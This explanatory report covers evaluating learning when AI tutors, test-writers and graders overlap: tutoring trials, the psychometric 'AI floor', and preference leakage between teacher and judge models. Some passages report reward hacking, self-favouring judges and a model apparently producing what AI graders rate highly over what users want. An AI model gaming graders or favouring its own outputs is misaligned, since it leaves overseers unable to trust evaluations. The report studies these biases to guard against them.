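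Even a perfect test could not have isolated the AI tutor's effect, because students in the chosen grades got the tutor and a new set of exercises together, while many of the others used different practice software without an AI tutor. Earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Students also made little use of Khanmigo, with the typical student messaging it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake. The gain is probably real learning, but there is little evidence that the AI tutor caused it.

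Khan Academy's founder emphasised a higher figure from the same trial, 0.14 SD, in Khan, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the estimated effect of a full year of actual participation in the trial's second year. The lower figure averages over everyone who started remedial mathematics in the chosen grades, including students who later left. Oreopoulos and Low kept the leavers because students leave when their scores improve, so dropping them would have removed some of the students the programme had helped most.

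### Are course grades an independent measure?

In the American university trial, instructors graded their own students as usual, so the AI tutor played no part in grading. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their classes in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Use of the course website also fell by 0.90 SD.

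This result is worrying for anyone planning to give every student such a tool. Students care more about final grades than about a researcher's quiz, and a semester is long enough for bad habits to develop. But grades often include attendance, participation and punctuality as well as knowledge of the subject, so they can change even when what a student knows doesn't.

Suppose participation counts for 10% of a grade, and students ask the AI assistant questions they used to post on the course website. If the average participation mark drops from 90 to 70, the average final grade falls by 2 points out of 100, even if exam marks don't change. With an SD of 8 points, that is 0.25 SD. These numbers are hypothetical, but the large drop in website use makes such an effect plausible. Time spent on the assistant also may not count as participation, so the 0.90 SD drop could overstate how much less the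 students studied.

Instructors can introduce artifacts too:

- An instructor who grades on a curve, giving roughly the same average every semester, hides any general loss or gain in learning.
- Instructors knew whether their classes had the assistant. Some may have set harder assignments because of it, or marked polished work more suspiciously.
- Students in either group may have used ChatGPT or a similar tool for graded coursework, which would raise grades without a matching rise in unaided ability.

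The trial also randomized instructors rather than individual students. If instructors' average grades vary with an SD of 0.4 for reasons unrelated to learning, the difference between two random groups of 15 instructors will have a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/15), or about 0.15 SD. A good analysis includes this in its margin of error, but no statistical adjustment can correct for instructors who changed their grading because of the AI. A common final exam, marked by people who didn't know which sections had the assistant, would have given much clearer evidence about learning. The grades do support the narrower conclusion that adding this assistant to a course didn't improve students' performance in the course and may have made it worse.

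### Has any tutor written or marked its own outcome test?

There appears to be no published randomised trial in which the tutoring AI is known to have written or marked the test that decided the result. The published summaries of the Turkish, Harvard and Nigerian trials don't name the markers, but nothing in them suggests that the tutor marked the tests. So nobody has measured how large the artifact would be if the same AI taught the students, wrote the test and marked it.

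The trial by Harrison and colleagues comes closest to testing a single AI that both teaches and tests. They studied Medly, an AI tutor that gives English students practice at written science questions and marks their answers against exam boards' criteria. Students revised one topic for four weeks, either with Medly for about half an hour a week or with materials they chose themselves. The outcome test had five questions worth 35 marks in total. An AI marked the answers, and the class teacher checked the marks and could change them. Harrison and colleagues do not say which AI it was or who wrote the questions.

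The Medly group scored 2.56 marks higher, or 0.33 SD. That is about half a mark per question, so a small marking advantage could account for all of it. Such an advantage is possible if the students had learned to write in a way that earned higher marks from the marking AI, especially if Medly itself was the marker. Some of that would be real learning, because the exam boards' criteria also give marks for setting out an answer in certain ways. The teachers' checks should have caught the most obvious marking mistakes, but a teacher who starts from a suggested mark may be reluctant to change it. There is also no indication that the teachers were blinded to which students had used Medly.

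The trial also has problems unrelated to AI marking. Medly paid for it, and 31% of the students who took the first test missed the second, with more losses in the comparison group. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary and recommend independent marking in future trials. The test questions were not available on Medly during the trial, so students can't have memorised the answers there.

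*StudentBench* (2026) shows how researchers can guard against a tutor that teaches to the test. Students took a pre-test for the GRE, the graduate admission test, then spent an hour with a human or AI tutor and took a post-test with different questions. The AI tutors saw each student's mistakes on the pre-test and wrote their own practice problems, but had no access to the post-test. Researchers also instructed them not to speculate about its questions. This was meant to prevent reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to represent. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, with equivalence defined as a difference of less than 0.25 SD.

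These precautions deal with the questions themselves. A model trained on many published GRE questions may still tutor towards their usual style, but so might an experienced human tutor, and most students want that kind of preparation from GRE tutoring.

Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a British trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi in which teaching and testing partly overlapped. An AI drafted messages for 165 students aged 13 to 15, and a human tutor approved or edited each one. Students then answered questions on the same platform, and those who had received the AI's help did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. Both groups used the same platform for lessons and tests.

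### What does an average across studies mix together?

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate, which can easily hide whether students had AI help during the test. In *Does ChatGPT Enhance Student Learning?*, a meta-analysis of ChatGPT experiments, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that 9 of the 51 studies measuring academic performance let students use ChatGPT in the assessment, and 33 did not say whether they did. Only the remaining 9 clearly tested students without it.

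The number of assisted assessments could therefore be anything from 9 to 42. Suppose that having ChatGPT raises scores by 0.8 SD in an assisted assessment and by 0.2 SD in an unaided one. If all studies count equally, the average is

(9 × 0.8 + 42 × 0.2)/51 = 0.31

with 9 assisted assessments, and

(42 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.2)/51 = 0.69

with 42. The average would more than double, although the effect of each kind of study hadn't changed. An average of 0.69 might be a fair description of how much ChatGPT improves students' work, but it would be a badly misleading estimate of how much they learn from it.

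More recent reviews haven't settled how much the choice of test matters. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in effects between types of measurement tool. This may still be compatible with the older finding that researchers get larger effects on their own tests, because a comparison between groups of studies can easily miss a real difference, particularly when the studies also vary in subject, length and quality.

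Contractor and Reyes calculated an average effect on test scores of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, which is a lower and probably more useful benchmark. Individual results vary widely. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, for example, found no significant effect on performance in an introductory marketing course.

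### Comparing one trial with another

The table shouldn't be used to rank the tutors, because any of several differences between the trials could account for much of Google's large lead over Khanmigo. In both trials, children of about the same age studied mathematics and took tests that the tutoring companies hadn't written. But Oxford MeasurEd aimed half its questions at the topics of an eight-week trial, whereas MAP covers mathematics much more broadly and Oreopoulos and Low followed students over two years. The Tennessee students had all fallen behind, and many in the comparison group already had good practice software. In Sierra Leone, the comparison was with ordinary lessons, and the students who gained most from Gemini were already strong at mathematics.

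Most of these trials also used models that companies have since replaced. A better model may explain fractions more clearly, or it may just give away the answer more fluently. Harrison and colleagues recommend repeating small randomised trials as a product changes, which would help only if the tests stayed comparable from one trial to the next.

Converting effects into months of learning makes the comparison even harder. Google and Fab AI equate their 0.26 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Barshay describes a non-randomised American study of another AI tutor, Goblins. The organisation that commissioned the study equated a difference of 0.11 SD with about three additional months of learning. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would equal about seven months instead of more than a year. Both conversions may be right, because students in the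 two settings normally progress at different speeds. But if a school compared the two products by months gained, the difference would mostly reflect the conversions.

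## How can a person's skill be measured when AI is allowed in the test?

Nearly all of these trials tested students without AI. Allowing AI changes what the test measures from unaided ability to ability with the tool, which is sometimes the right thing to measure. For example, if a café gives its staff an AI assistant for ordering supplies, the owner cares whether a new worker will order the right amount of flour with it.

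Peh and colleagues review how examiners adapted when they allowed earlier tools in tests. Open-book exams could ask students to apply facts instead of recalling them, since the book supplied the facts. Students with calculators still had to decide what to compute. The SAT began to permit calculators in 1994, and NAEP sorts its mathematics questions into calculator-inactive, calculator-neutral and calculator-active ones. When PISA, an international school survey, tested collaboration in 2015, it used scripted computer partners that behaved the same way for every student.

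None of these solutions works well for a language model. It can often do the whole task, including the application, and a script would remove the mistakes that a good user has to catch.

### The AI floor

Suppose the café asks job candidates to turn a recipe for 8 people into a flour order for 30, with the AI available. Some candidates can check the AI's working against the recipe and the stock list, while the rest can only paste in the task and send back whatever the AI writes.

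Peh and colleagues assume that everyone does one or the other. A person who can do the human part of the task passes. A person who can't falls back on the AI's own answer and passes with probability c, the AI floor. If F(θ) is the chance that someone of ability θ can do the human part, the chance of passing is

P(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − F(θ)) × c = c + (1 − c)F(θ)

F follows the two-parameter model, logit(F) = a(θ − b). The result has the same form as the three-parameter IRT model, in which c accounts for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options succeeds about a quarter of the time, but an AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1. For a question like 2/3 + 1/6, the floor is practically 1, so the answer is no evidence about the person.

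If 100 candidates each have an even chance of being able to do the task, about 50 can do it, and they pass. The other 50 copy the AI, and with a floor of 0.4, about 20 of them pass too. So about 70 candidates pass, and two in seven of them passed by copying.

The cost of this can be worked out from Fisher information, which measures how well an item distinguishes between people close to a given ability:

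I = (P′)² / (P(1 − P))

P′ is the slope of P, or how quickly the chance of passing rises with ability. Without a floor, the information is I₀ = a²F(1 − F). With a floor, the slope shrinks to (1 − c)aF(1 − F), and 1 − P becomes (1 − c)(1 − F). Substituting both gives

I = ((1 − c)F/P) × a²F(1 − F) = (1 − c/P) × I₀

since (1 − c)F is just P − c. With c = 0.4 and P = 0.7, the factor is 1 − 0.4/0.7, so about 43% of the information remains.

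The standard error of a person's estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Without a floor, twenty items with a discrimination of 1.2 would measure our borderline candidates with a standard error of 0.37. A floor of 0.4 on every item raises it to 0.57, and the café would need about 47 items to get back to 0.37. The loss is worse for weaker candidates. Someone with a 10% chance of doing the human part passes an item 46% of the time, and the floor leaves only 13% of the information, so the test can barely distinguish a person with a little skill from one with none.

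### Which copier should designers worry about?

Test developers can estimate an AI floor in advance by running the AI on the task many times, whereas they can estimate a guessing rate only after people have answered the question. A few runs are not enough. If the AI fails all n runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is about 0.45 after five runs and 0.26 after ten, and it doesn't fall below 0.10 until the 29th.

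Those runs also have to use the most successful strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill being tested. A candidate might paste the whole task, paste it in pieces, pass on each new message as it arrives or make mechanical edits to the AI's reply. On one of Peh and colleagues' items, the AI left in a fault that a careful person would remove. It did so in all 10 runs when they pasted the task in pieces, but in only 4 of 10 when they pasted it whole. A designer who tried only pasting in pieces would put the floor near zero, but if that fault decides the result, a candidate who pastes the whole task will pass about six times in ten.

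*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* gives two more examples from Anthropic's hiring test for engineers, which lets candidates use AI. Claude Opus 4.5 found the most efficient solution to one draft problem only after Hume, who wrote the paper, gave it longer to think. On another version of the test, it stopped at what seemed to be a hard limit, but got past it once Hume told it what score was possible. A candidate could change the thinking setting or name an ambitious target without understanding either problem.

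### When the AI improves

The floor depends on the model, so it can change when the model does. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of doing the human part of each item on a 20-item test. With a floor of 0.375, P is 0.5 and the expected score is 10. If a new model raises the floor to 0.75, P rises to 0.8 and the expected score to 16, even though the person has learned nothing.

Peh and colleagues therefore treat a new model as a new form of the test. Developers have to estimate every floor again, retire the items that now fail and link the two forms through anchors. The anchors' floors may have moved too, so developers have to check them before relying on the anchors. Small changes in wording can also matter. In one task, adding six facts that made no difference to the human part cut the rate at which the AI left its fault from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10.

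Hume has replaced the test twice as Claude models improved. More than 1,000 candidates took the original version, which gave them four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the same time limit. Hume rebuilt the test around the point where that model began to struggle, but several months later Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the new two-hour limit. The third version uses puzzles with an unusual, tightly restricted set of instructions. Early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work, but Hume regrets that the test no longer resembles the job.

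Some defences should last longer than others. If the café's candidates learn halfway through the task that six guests have cancelled, anyone who pasted the original task into the AI and sends its reply unchanged will fail, however good the model is. But a candidate who also pastes in the cancellation may still pass.

Another defence is to switch the AI off after candidates submit their work, then ask them questions about that work. In Peh and colleagues' design, an answer is right if it correctly describes what the candidate submitted, even if the work is wrong. This separates the quality of the work from whether candidates know what they submitted. The design may also favour people who read and write fluently, but nobody has checked this.

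### About 700 simulated runs

Peh and colleagues tested these ideas in October 2026 while designing 16 questions and a short starting-level check. They saved about 700 runs in which a current commercial model did the tasks using low-effort strategies. Many traditional ways of making a task harder had no effect on the model's performance. It completed a multi-step calculation correctly in all 5 runs, noticed in all 10 runs that two figures conflicted, and corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source.

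Ten of the 16 questions passed the check against a plain copier based on the submitted work. Only three of those ten still passed in every condition against the strongest low-effort strategies. Three more passed only against someone who pastes once and doesn't pass on later messages, and the other four needed follow-up questions with the AI off.

In a separate grading test, the researchers graded 155 plain-copier runs on 12 questions. One reached the passing standard, 85 reached the basic level below it and 69 fell short of that. This is encouraging because the test should rarely pass copiers. But these were plain copiers, and the designers had revised questions until the same model failed them. The average could also hide one or two questions on which copiers score much higher.

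The researchers work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of this kind, the SIAA Standard. All their evidence so far comes from simulation, and an AI assistant marked the roughly 700 runs. They acknowledge that they still need to:

- test real copiers and real careful users
- compare the automated marker with human raters
- check whether results hold across different questions and different runs of the AI
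- compare scores with supervisors' judgements of people's work
- have a panel set the pass mark.

Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in this kind of test. When researchers told an AI to play candidates who shared too much data or checked too much, it mostly acted carefully anyway.

### Do real people copy?

The model assumes that anyone without the skill will do at least as well as the AI does alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard AI benchmark. People answered some alone and others by chatting with one of two AI models, and earned a small bonus for each right answer. The AI models also answered every question alone.

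With GPT-4o, people did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. They often didn't give it the full question. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern of a benchmark, in which the person repeats the question, the model answers and the person submits that answer. In over 300 conversations, the person submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations.

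On those questions the AI floor was practically 1, yet people still scored below it. Ordinary users may therefore gain less from copying than simulations suggest. But job candidates have more incentive to find the best strategy than people offered a ten-cent bonus, and once they learn to paste in the whole question, the simulated floor should be more accurate. For an important test, it seems safer to plan for candidates who know how to copy well.

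*ChatBench* also shows that a person's skill can't be measured by subtracting the score the AI gets alone from the score the person gets with it. The two scores were only loosely related across questions, with a correlation of about 0.45, when it would have been around 0.9 if people had just reproduced the model's performance. Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b, but its lead shrank to 9 points when people used the models straight away and 5 when they tried each question themselves first. Both models are old now, and people may do better or worse with current ones.

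### Is skill with AI a separate ability?

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides evidence that skill with AI is a distinct trait. It analysed the *ChatBench* answers of 667 people, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. A model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted answers clearly better than a model with one ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so people who did better alone tended to do better with AI, but far from always.

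Most people answered only three questions alone, which is very little evidence of their ability. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Squaring the correlations shows that people's ability when working alone predicts 12% of the variation in their ability with AI in the first case and 41% in the second. The two abilities seem to be distinct, but nobody knows yet how distinct. Both papers use the same data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

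GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right by itself, so Riedl and Weidmann checked whether "ability with AI" was mostly a willingness to accept its answers. They estimated the ability separately on questions the AI could and couldn't solve alone, and the two estimates correlated at 0.80. People also improved on the questions the AI couldn't solve. Those whose messages took account of what the AI knew did better with it but not detectably better alone. This might be because their messages were better written, rather than because they had any special insight into the AI.

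The result may not extend to other ways of using AI. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment in which people received the AI's advice but couldn't talk to it. These people gained only where the advice was right and did worse than people working alone wherever it was wrong. They also differed greatly in how readily they deferred to the AI. A person who always defers will look skilled with an accurate model and unskilled with a poor one, so a score earned with one AI may not hold with another.

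The gap between the two abilities also makes secret AI use hard to prove from scores. If a student does well on an exam at home and badly in a supervised room, AI is one explanation among several. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) models a class as a mixture of students whose two exam scores reflect the same ability and students whose two scores are unrelated. The result describes the class as a whole and doesn't show whether any particular student cheated.

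### Questions that separate people from chatbots

Designers looking for questions with a low floor could start with those that are unusually hard for AI. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used DIF to find such questions. It compared how students and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test did on each question. The data came from the mathematics part of a university entrance exam and a 22-question chemistry test that 931 students had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, took each test 20 times.

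To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Their preferred method, based on logistic regression, flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test it wrongly flagged three questions more than 10% of the time, and all three were poor at separating strong students from weak ones anyway. These are some of the more reliable results from the chemistry test:

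| Topic of the question | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Easier, at equal ability, for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of mass | 48% | 98% | Chatbots |
| Oxidising and reducing agents | 37% | 80% | Chatbots |
| Models of solutions | 97% | 67% | Students |
| Volumes of gases | 78% | 37% | Students |

Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did well on questions where a firm rule applies but students tend to follow a mistaken intuition. Students did better on questions that depended on a diagram, subtle wording or a long chain of steps.

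The floor still has to be estimated separately, because DIF shows whether a question is harder for chatbots than their overall score would predict, while the floor depends on how often they answer it correctly. The question about models of solutions favours students, but someone who copied from a randomly chosen chatbot would still get it right two times in three. For people whose ability matches the question's difficulty, that would leave only about 20% of its information. A real candidate would choose the best chatbot, so the average of old and new ones probably understates how often copying would succeed. Also, no person in this study used a chatbot to answer the questions.

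### When the assisting AI also writes or marks the test

*Framing, Judging, Steering* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that comes close to combining all the roles. The system splits skill with AI into specifying a task, finding faults in the AI's answer and getting the AI to correct them. AI writes the vague initial task, the marking scheme and a solution with deliberate faults, then responds to the student's corrections and grades all three skills.

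They tried it on 80 simulated learners, using one model to play the learners and another to grade them. Making a learner better at specifying tasks raised its grade for that skill by 0.62 on a three-point scale and hardly changed its other two grades, which suggests that the grading model can distinguish the skills. But no person has checked that the planted faults are actual faults, or compared the model's grades with an expert's.

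Experiments on AI alone suggest a risk that a model will score too high on a test it wrote. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write tests and then take them. On their own mathematics tests, models had an average advantage worth about 10% of a typical model's score. Most of it came from wrong answers in the key, because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that marking adds to the problem. Among three models translating into English, Claude Opus 4 ranked 0.09 places higher than on its rivals' tests when it only wrote the texts, and 0.55 places higher when it also marked the translations.

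Neither study involved people using AI, so what follows is inference. Suppose the café's assistant writes a 20-question test with three wrong answers in the key, and makes the same three mistakes when it helps candidates. A candidate who copies its answers scores 20, while a careful one who corrects all three mistakes scores 17. On those three questions, more skilled candidates are less likely to get the mark, and the AI's success rate is no longer a lower limit on a candidate's.

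An AI marker that favours text like its own could do harm that is harder to notice. If it wrongly passed a third of the AI's failing answers, a floor of 0.4 would rise to 0.6, and the information left at the item's difficulty would fall from 43% to 25%. Peh and colleagues recommend using a marker from a different model family, though models from different families may favour the same kinds of text.

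Running the copier through the test in advance should expose both problems, because the copier would pass too often. But if the company then lets the same AI revise the questions until its own answers fail, some questions may end up with a correct answer marked wrong in the key. A careful person would then fail along with the copier. Peh and colleagues require that a careful user be able to get full marks, but they allow that user to be simulated, and a simulated user built on the same AI might accept the same wrong key.

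## What happens when one AI trains and grades another?

Suppose a company wants a small, cheap model that can answer children's questions about fractions. It asks a large model to write 30,000 good answers and trains the small model to imitate them. Developers call this distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. To evaluate the student, the company asks the large model whether the student's answers are better than a rival's. The large model has now both taught and graded the student, much as the fractions tutor did with the child.

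An AI that trains and grades another may also have written the exam. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) had 11 models write short questions about cause and effect, then answer their own. The best model, LLaMA2-70B, chose the answer in its own key 86% of the time, but people agreed with the key on only 46% of its questions. So on at least about 40% of the questions, the model chose the key's answer when people didn't. These models are old, and current ones would probably write better questions. But a student trained on its teacher's answers might well repeat any mistakes left in the teacher's key.

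### Seen the test, or trained by the judge?

Test contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. *CoreEval* (2025) deliberately contaminated eight open models by training them on test questions and answers. One of its measures of the gain combines better understanding of the task with memorised answers, and another isolates the effect of having seen the test. A trial of a tutor involves the same split between impact and artifact.

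The company's student may have picked up the teacher's habits, such as numbered steps and a cheerful closing line, without ever seeing an exam question. The teacher then rewards those habits when it acts as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem. It occurs when a judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data and, because of that relationship, gives the student higher scores than an unrelated judge equally good at assessing quality would.

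New questions are a good defence against contamination, because memorised answers are useless on them. They don't help with preference leakage, because the student will still answer in its teacher's style. Software that detects contamination doesn't help much either. According to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), the usual checks look for overlapping text or text that a model predicts suspiciously well. They can miss paraphrased copies, and they don't show whether two models are independent.

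### Three teachers that also judge

Li and colleagues used three models as both teachers and judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts. The students were Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, which have about 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose versions not yet trained to follow instructions, because developers often use another model's answers for that training. They trained a separate copy of each student on each teacher's answers, which produced three versions of Mistral and three of Qwen.

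The judges then compared two versions of the same student at a time on open-ended questions, 500 from a benchmark called Arena-Hard and 805 from another called AlpacaEval 2.0. These are the results for two versions of Mistral on AlpacaEval:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge declared its own student the winner. The leakage score measures how far apart the two judges are. For each student, it takes the win rate from the student's own teacher and works out how far this is above the average of the two judges, as a proportion of that average:

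excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95%, so its excess is (55.1 − 45.95)/45.95, or 19.9%. Gemini's student has an average of 54.05% and an excess of 16.9%. The leakage score is the average of the two excesses, 18.4%.

When two students are about equally good, the leakage score is close to the gap between the judges, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 percentage points. The same gap produces a larger score when one student is much better. If each judge favoured its own student, and one gave the stronger student 90% of the wins while the other gave it 70%, the gap would be 20 points but the leakage score would be 31%. Small differences between leakage scores therefore don't mean much.

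The averages across the two benchmarks were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large enough to decide which student wins, but all the high scores involve Gemini. Gemini also stood out in a small check in which three human annotators compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o less and LLaMA least. The experiment may therefore show more about Gemini 1.5 than about AI judges in general.

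A leakage score near zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and LLaMA are unbiased judges, however, because it compares them only with each other. If both rated numbered steps higher than people do, and both had taught their students to write them, the judges would agree and the score would be zero, even though both students would be overrated. Detecting this shared bias requires evidence from outside the system, as does detecting an artifact that is the same on every quiz item.

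### When is the leakage worst?

The closer the relationship between teacher and judge, the higher the score tended to be. Li and colleagues tested this with Mistral students, starting from GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge, with different prompts | 22.3% |
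| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Models from different series by the same company | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, GPT-4o or Gemini trained a Mistral model, which then wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. Most of the bias remained after this extra step. So a company could have this problem even if it had never used the judge's own answers.

The low figure in the last row may come partly from poor judging rather than from distance between the models. The judges there were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are weaker than the others. A judge that picked winners at random would give every student about half the wins, which would make the leakage score about zero.

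Leakage also depended on the training method. The 23.6% came from students that imitated their teacher's answers. Other students learned first from answers written by people, then wrote two answers to each prompt and learned from the teacher's choice between them. Their leakage score was 5.2%. Students that saw four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, with no training, scored −2.7%. Learning directly from a teacher's preferences leaked less than copying its answers. This is somewhat surprising, but copying passes on far more of the teacher's style.

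Mixing in other data reduced the bias without removing it. The researchers kept the total at 30,000 answers but took only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them from the teacher, and the rest from people or other models. The leakage score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which the problem vanished. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't find out the teacher's share.

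The evidence on student size is mixed. In tests with several sizes of LLaMA and Qwen models, the smallest students, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had the highest scores. Contamination usually affects larger models more, because they memorise more. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur constantly, such as format. But in the main experiment, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen had higher scores than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, though this may have nothing to do with size, since the two models come from different families.

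Questions with one right answer, such as mathematics problems, produced the least leakage, while writing and programming tasks produced more. Li and colleagues count programming as subjective because many different programs can do the same job. A company could avoid most of this difficulty by running the programs instead of asking a judge which looks better.

### Attempts to correct the judge

A judge might favour its student because it recognises its own style in the student's answers. When asked directly, the judges identified their students' answers about as well as by guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore contain detectable signs of which student wrote them, and a judge's failure to identify its student is no evidence that the judge is fair.

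To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers with the same content but without the original style, format or wording. Removing style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for the students of LLaMA and Gemini. Surface features therefore seem to explain part of the bias, and something else explains the rest, unless the rewriting missed some surface features.

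They also tried to correct GPT-4's judgements of answers from related models, using comparisons that people had already labelled. They measured error bias, which is the judge's error rate when people preferred the unrelated model's answer minus its error rate when people preferred the related model's. For example, if the judge was wrong in 30 of 100 cases of the first kind and 12 of 100 of the second, the error bias would be 18 percentage points. GPT-4's error bias was 17.8 points before any correction.

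Neither warning the judge to be impartial (error bias 18.3) nor paraphrasing (18.7) helped. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped slightly (15.6). Only estimating the judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusting for it had a large effect, reducing the error bias to 7.3. The researchers call these results preliminary. The correction also has to be re-estimated for new kinds of question, which makes an AI judge less convenient.

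There is limited evidence from public leaderboards that AI judges favor related models. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as its judge, while LMArena uses people's votes. Three sizes of Vicuna, a model related to GPT-4 through its training data, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. The difference is in the expected direction, but all three are versions of one model, and the leaderboards differ in other ways.

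### Do newer models have the same problem?

All the models in the main experiment are now old. Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 before the researchers finished their follow-up tests, so they used Gemini 2.0 for the rewriting experiment. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with the leading models of 2026.

The nearest thing to counter-evidence is *PADMÉ* (2026), which had 25 AI evaluators choose between records of AI agents at work and found no systematic self-preference. The evaluators were right about 74.9% of the time on records from one agent model and 65.1% on records from another. Models judging their own records followed much the same pattern, so the gaps reflected how hard the records were to judge. But both records in a pair apparently came from the same agent model, so the test could not show whether a judge would favour its own style over another model's. The study also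 didn't test judges on models they had trained.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's informal impression, and it concerns AI graders in general rather than a model's own teacher. Preference leakage looks well established for some older models but untested for new ones, so it seems sensible to assume that it still happens until somebody checks.

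### Giving models an adaptive test

Benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers, which treats all items alike. Item response theory, a method from psychometrics, can give AI developers a better measure by accounting for differences between items. It can also save them most of the work of testing.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system called ATLAS from the answers of more than 3,000 models to five benchmarks. It uses the three-parameter IRT model, whose lower limit allows for weak models that get an item right for the wrong reasons. The test works as follows:

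1. It starts with an item of average difficulty.
2. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability.
3. It finds the five unused items with the most Fisher information at that ability and picks one of them at random.
4. After at least 30 items, it stops once the standard error is small enough.

HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, has 5,600 items in this dataset, and ATLAS used an average of 41 of them. Its ability estimates differed from estimates based on all the items by 0.157 on average, on a scale where the models ranged from about −3 to 3. Across the five benchmarks, ATLAS used 30 to 89 items.

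Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved between 23% and 31% of them by more than ten places. Ten places is a small shift in a list of thousands, and the overall order stayed much the same. The main benefits are lower cost and a realistic standard error for each model.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Another use is to compare models that took different tests. New models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, and old models get nothing right on new ones, so no single benchmark can follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using

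logit(score) = α(C − D)

where C is the capability of a model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the two-parameter IRT model with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the expected scores would be about 33% and 88%.

The data contained 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one link the two. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer and set the zero point and the unit by fixing the values for the WinoGrande benchmark.

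This is easier in one way than linking children's quizzes, because a fixed version of a model doesn't get tired or learn between tests, so its ability stays the same however many it takes. But many of the scores came from outside sources that had run the models in different ways. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, and probably overestimated, because few models have done well on them yet.

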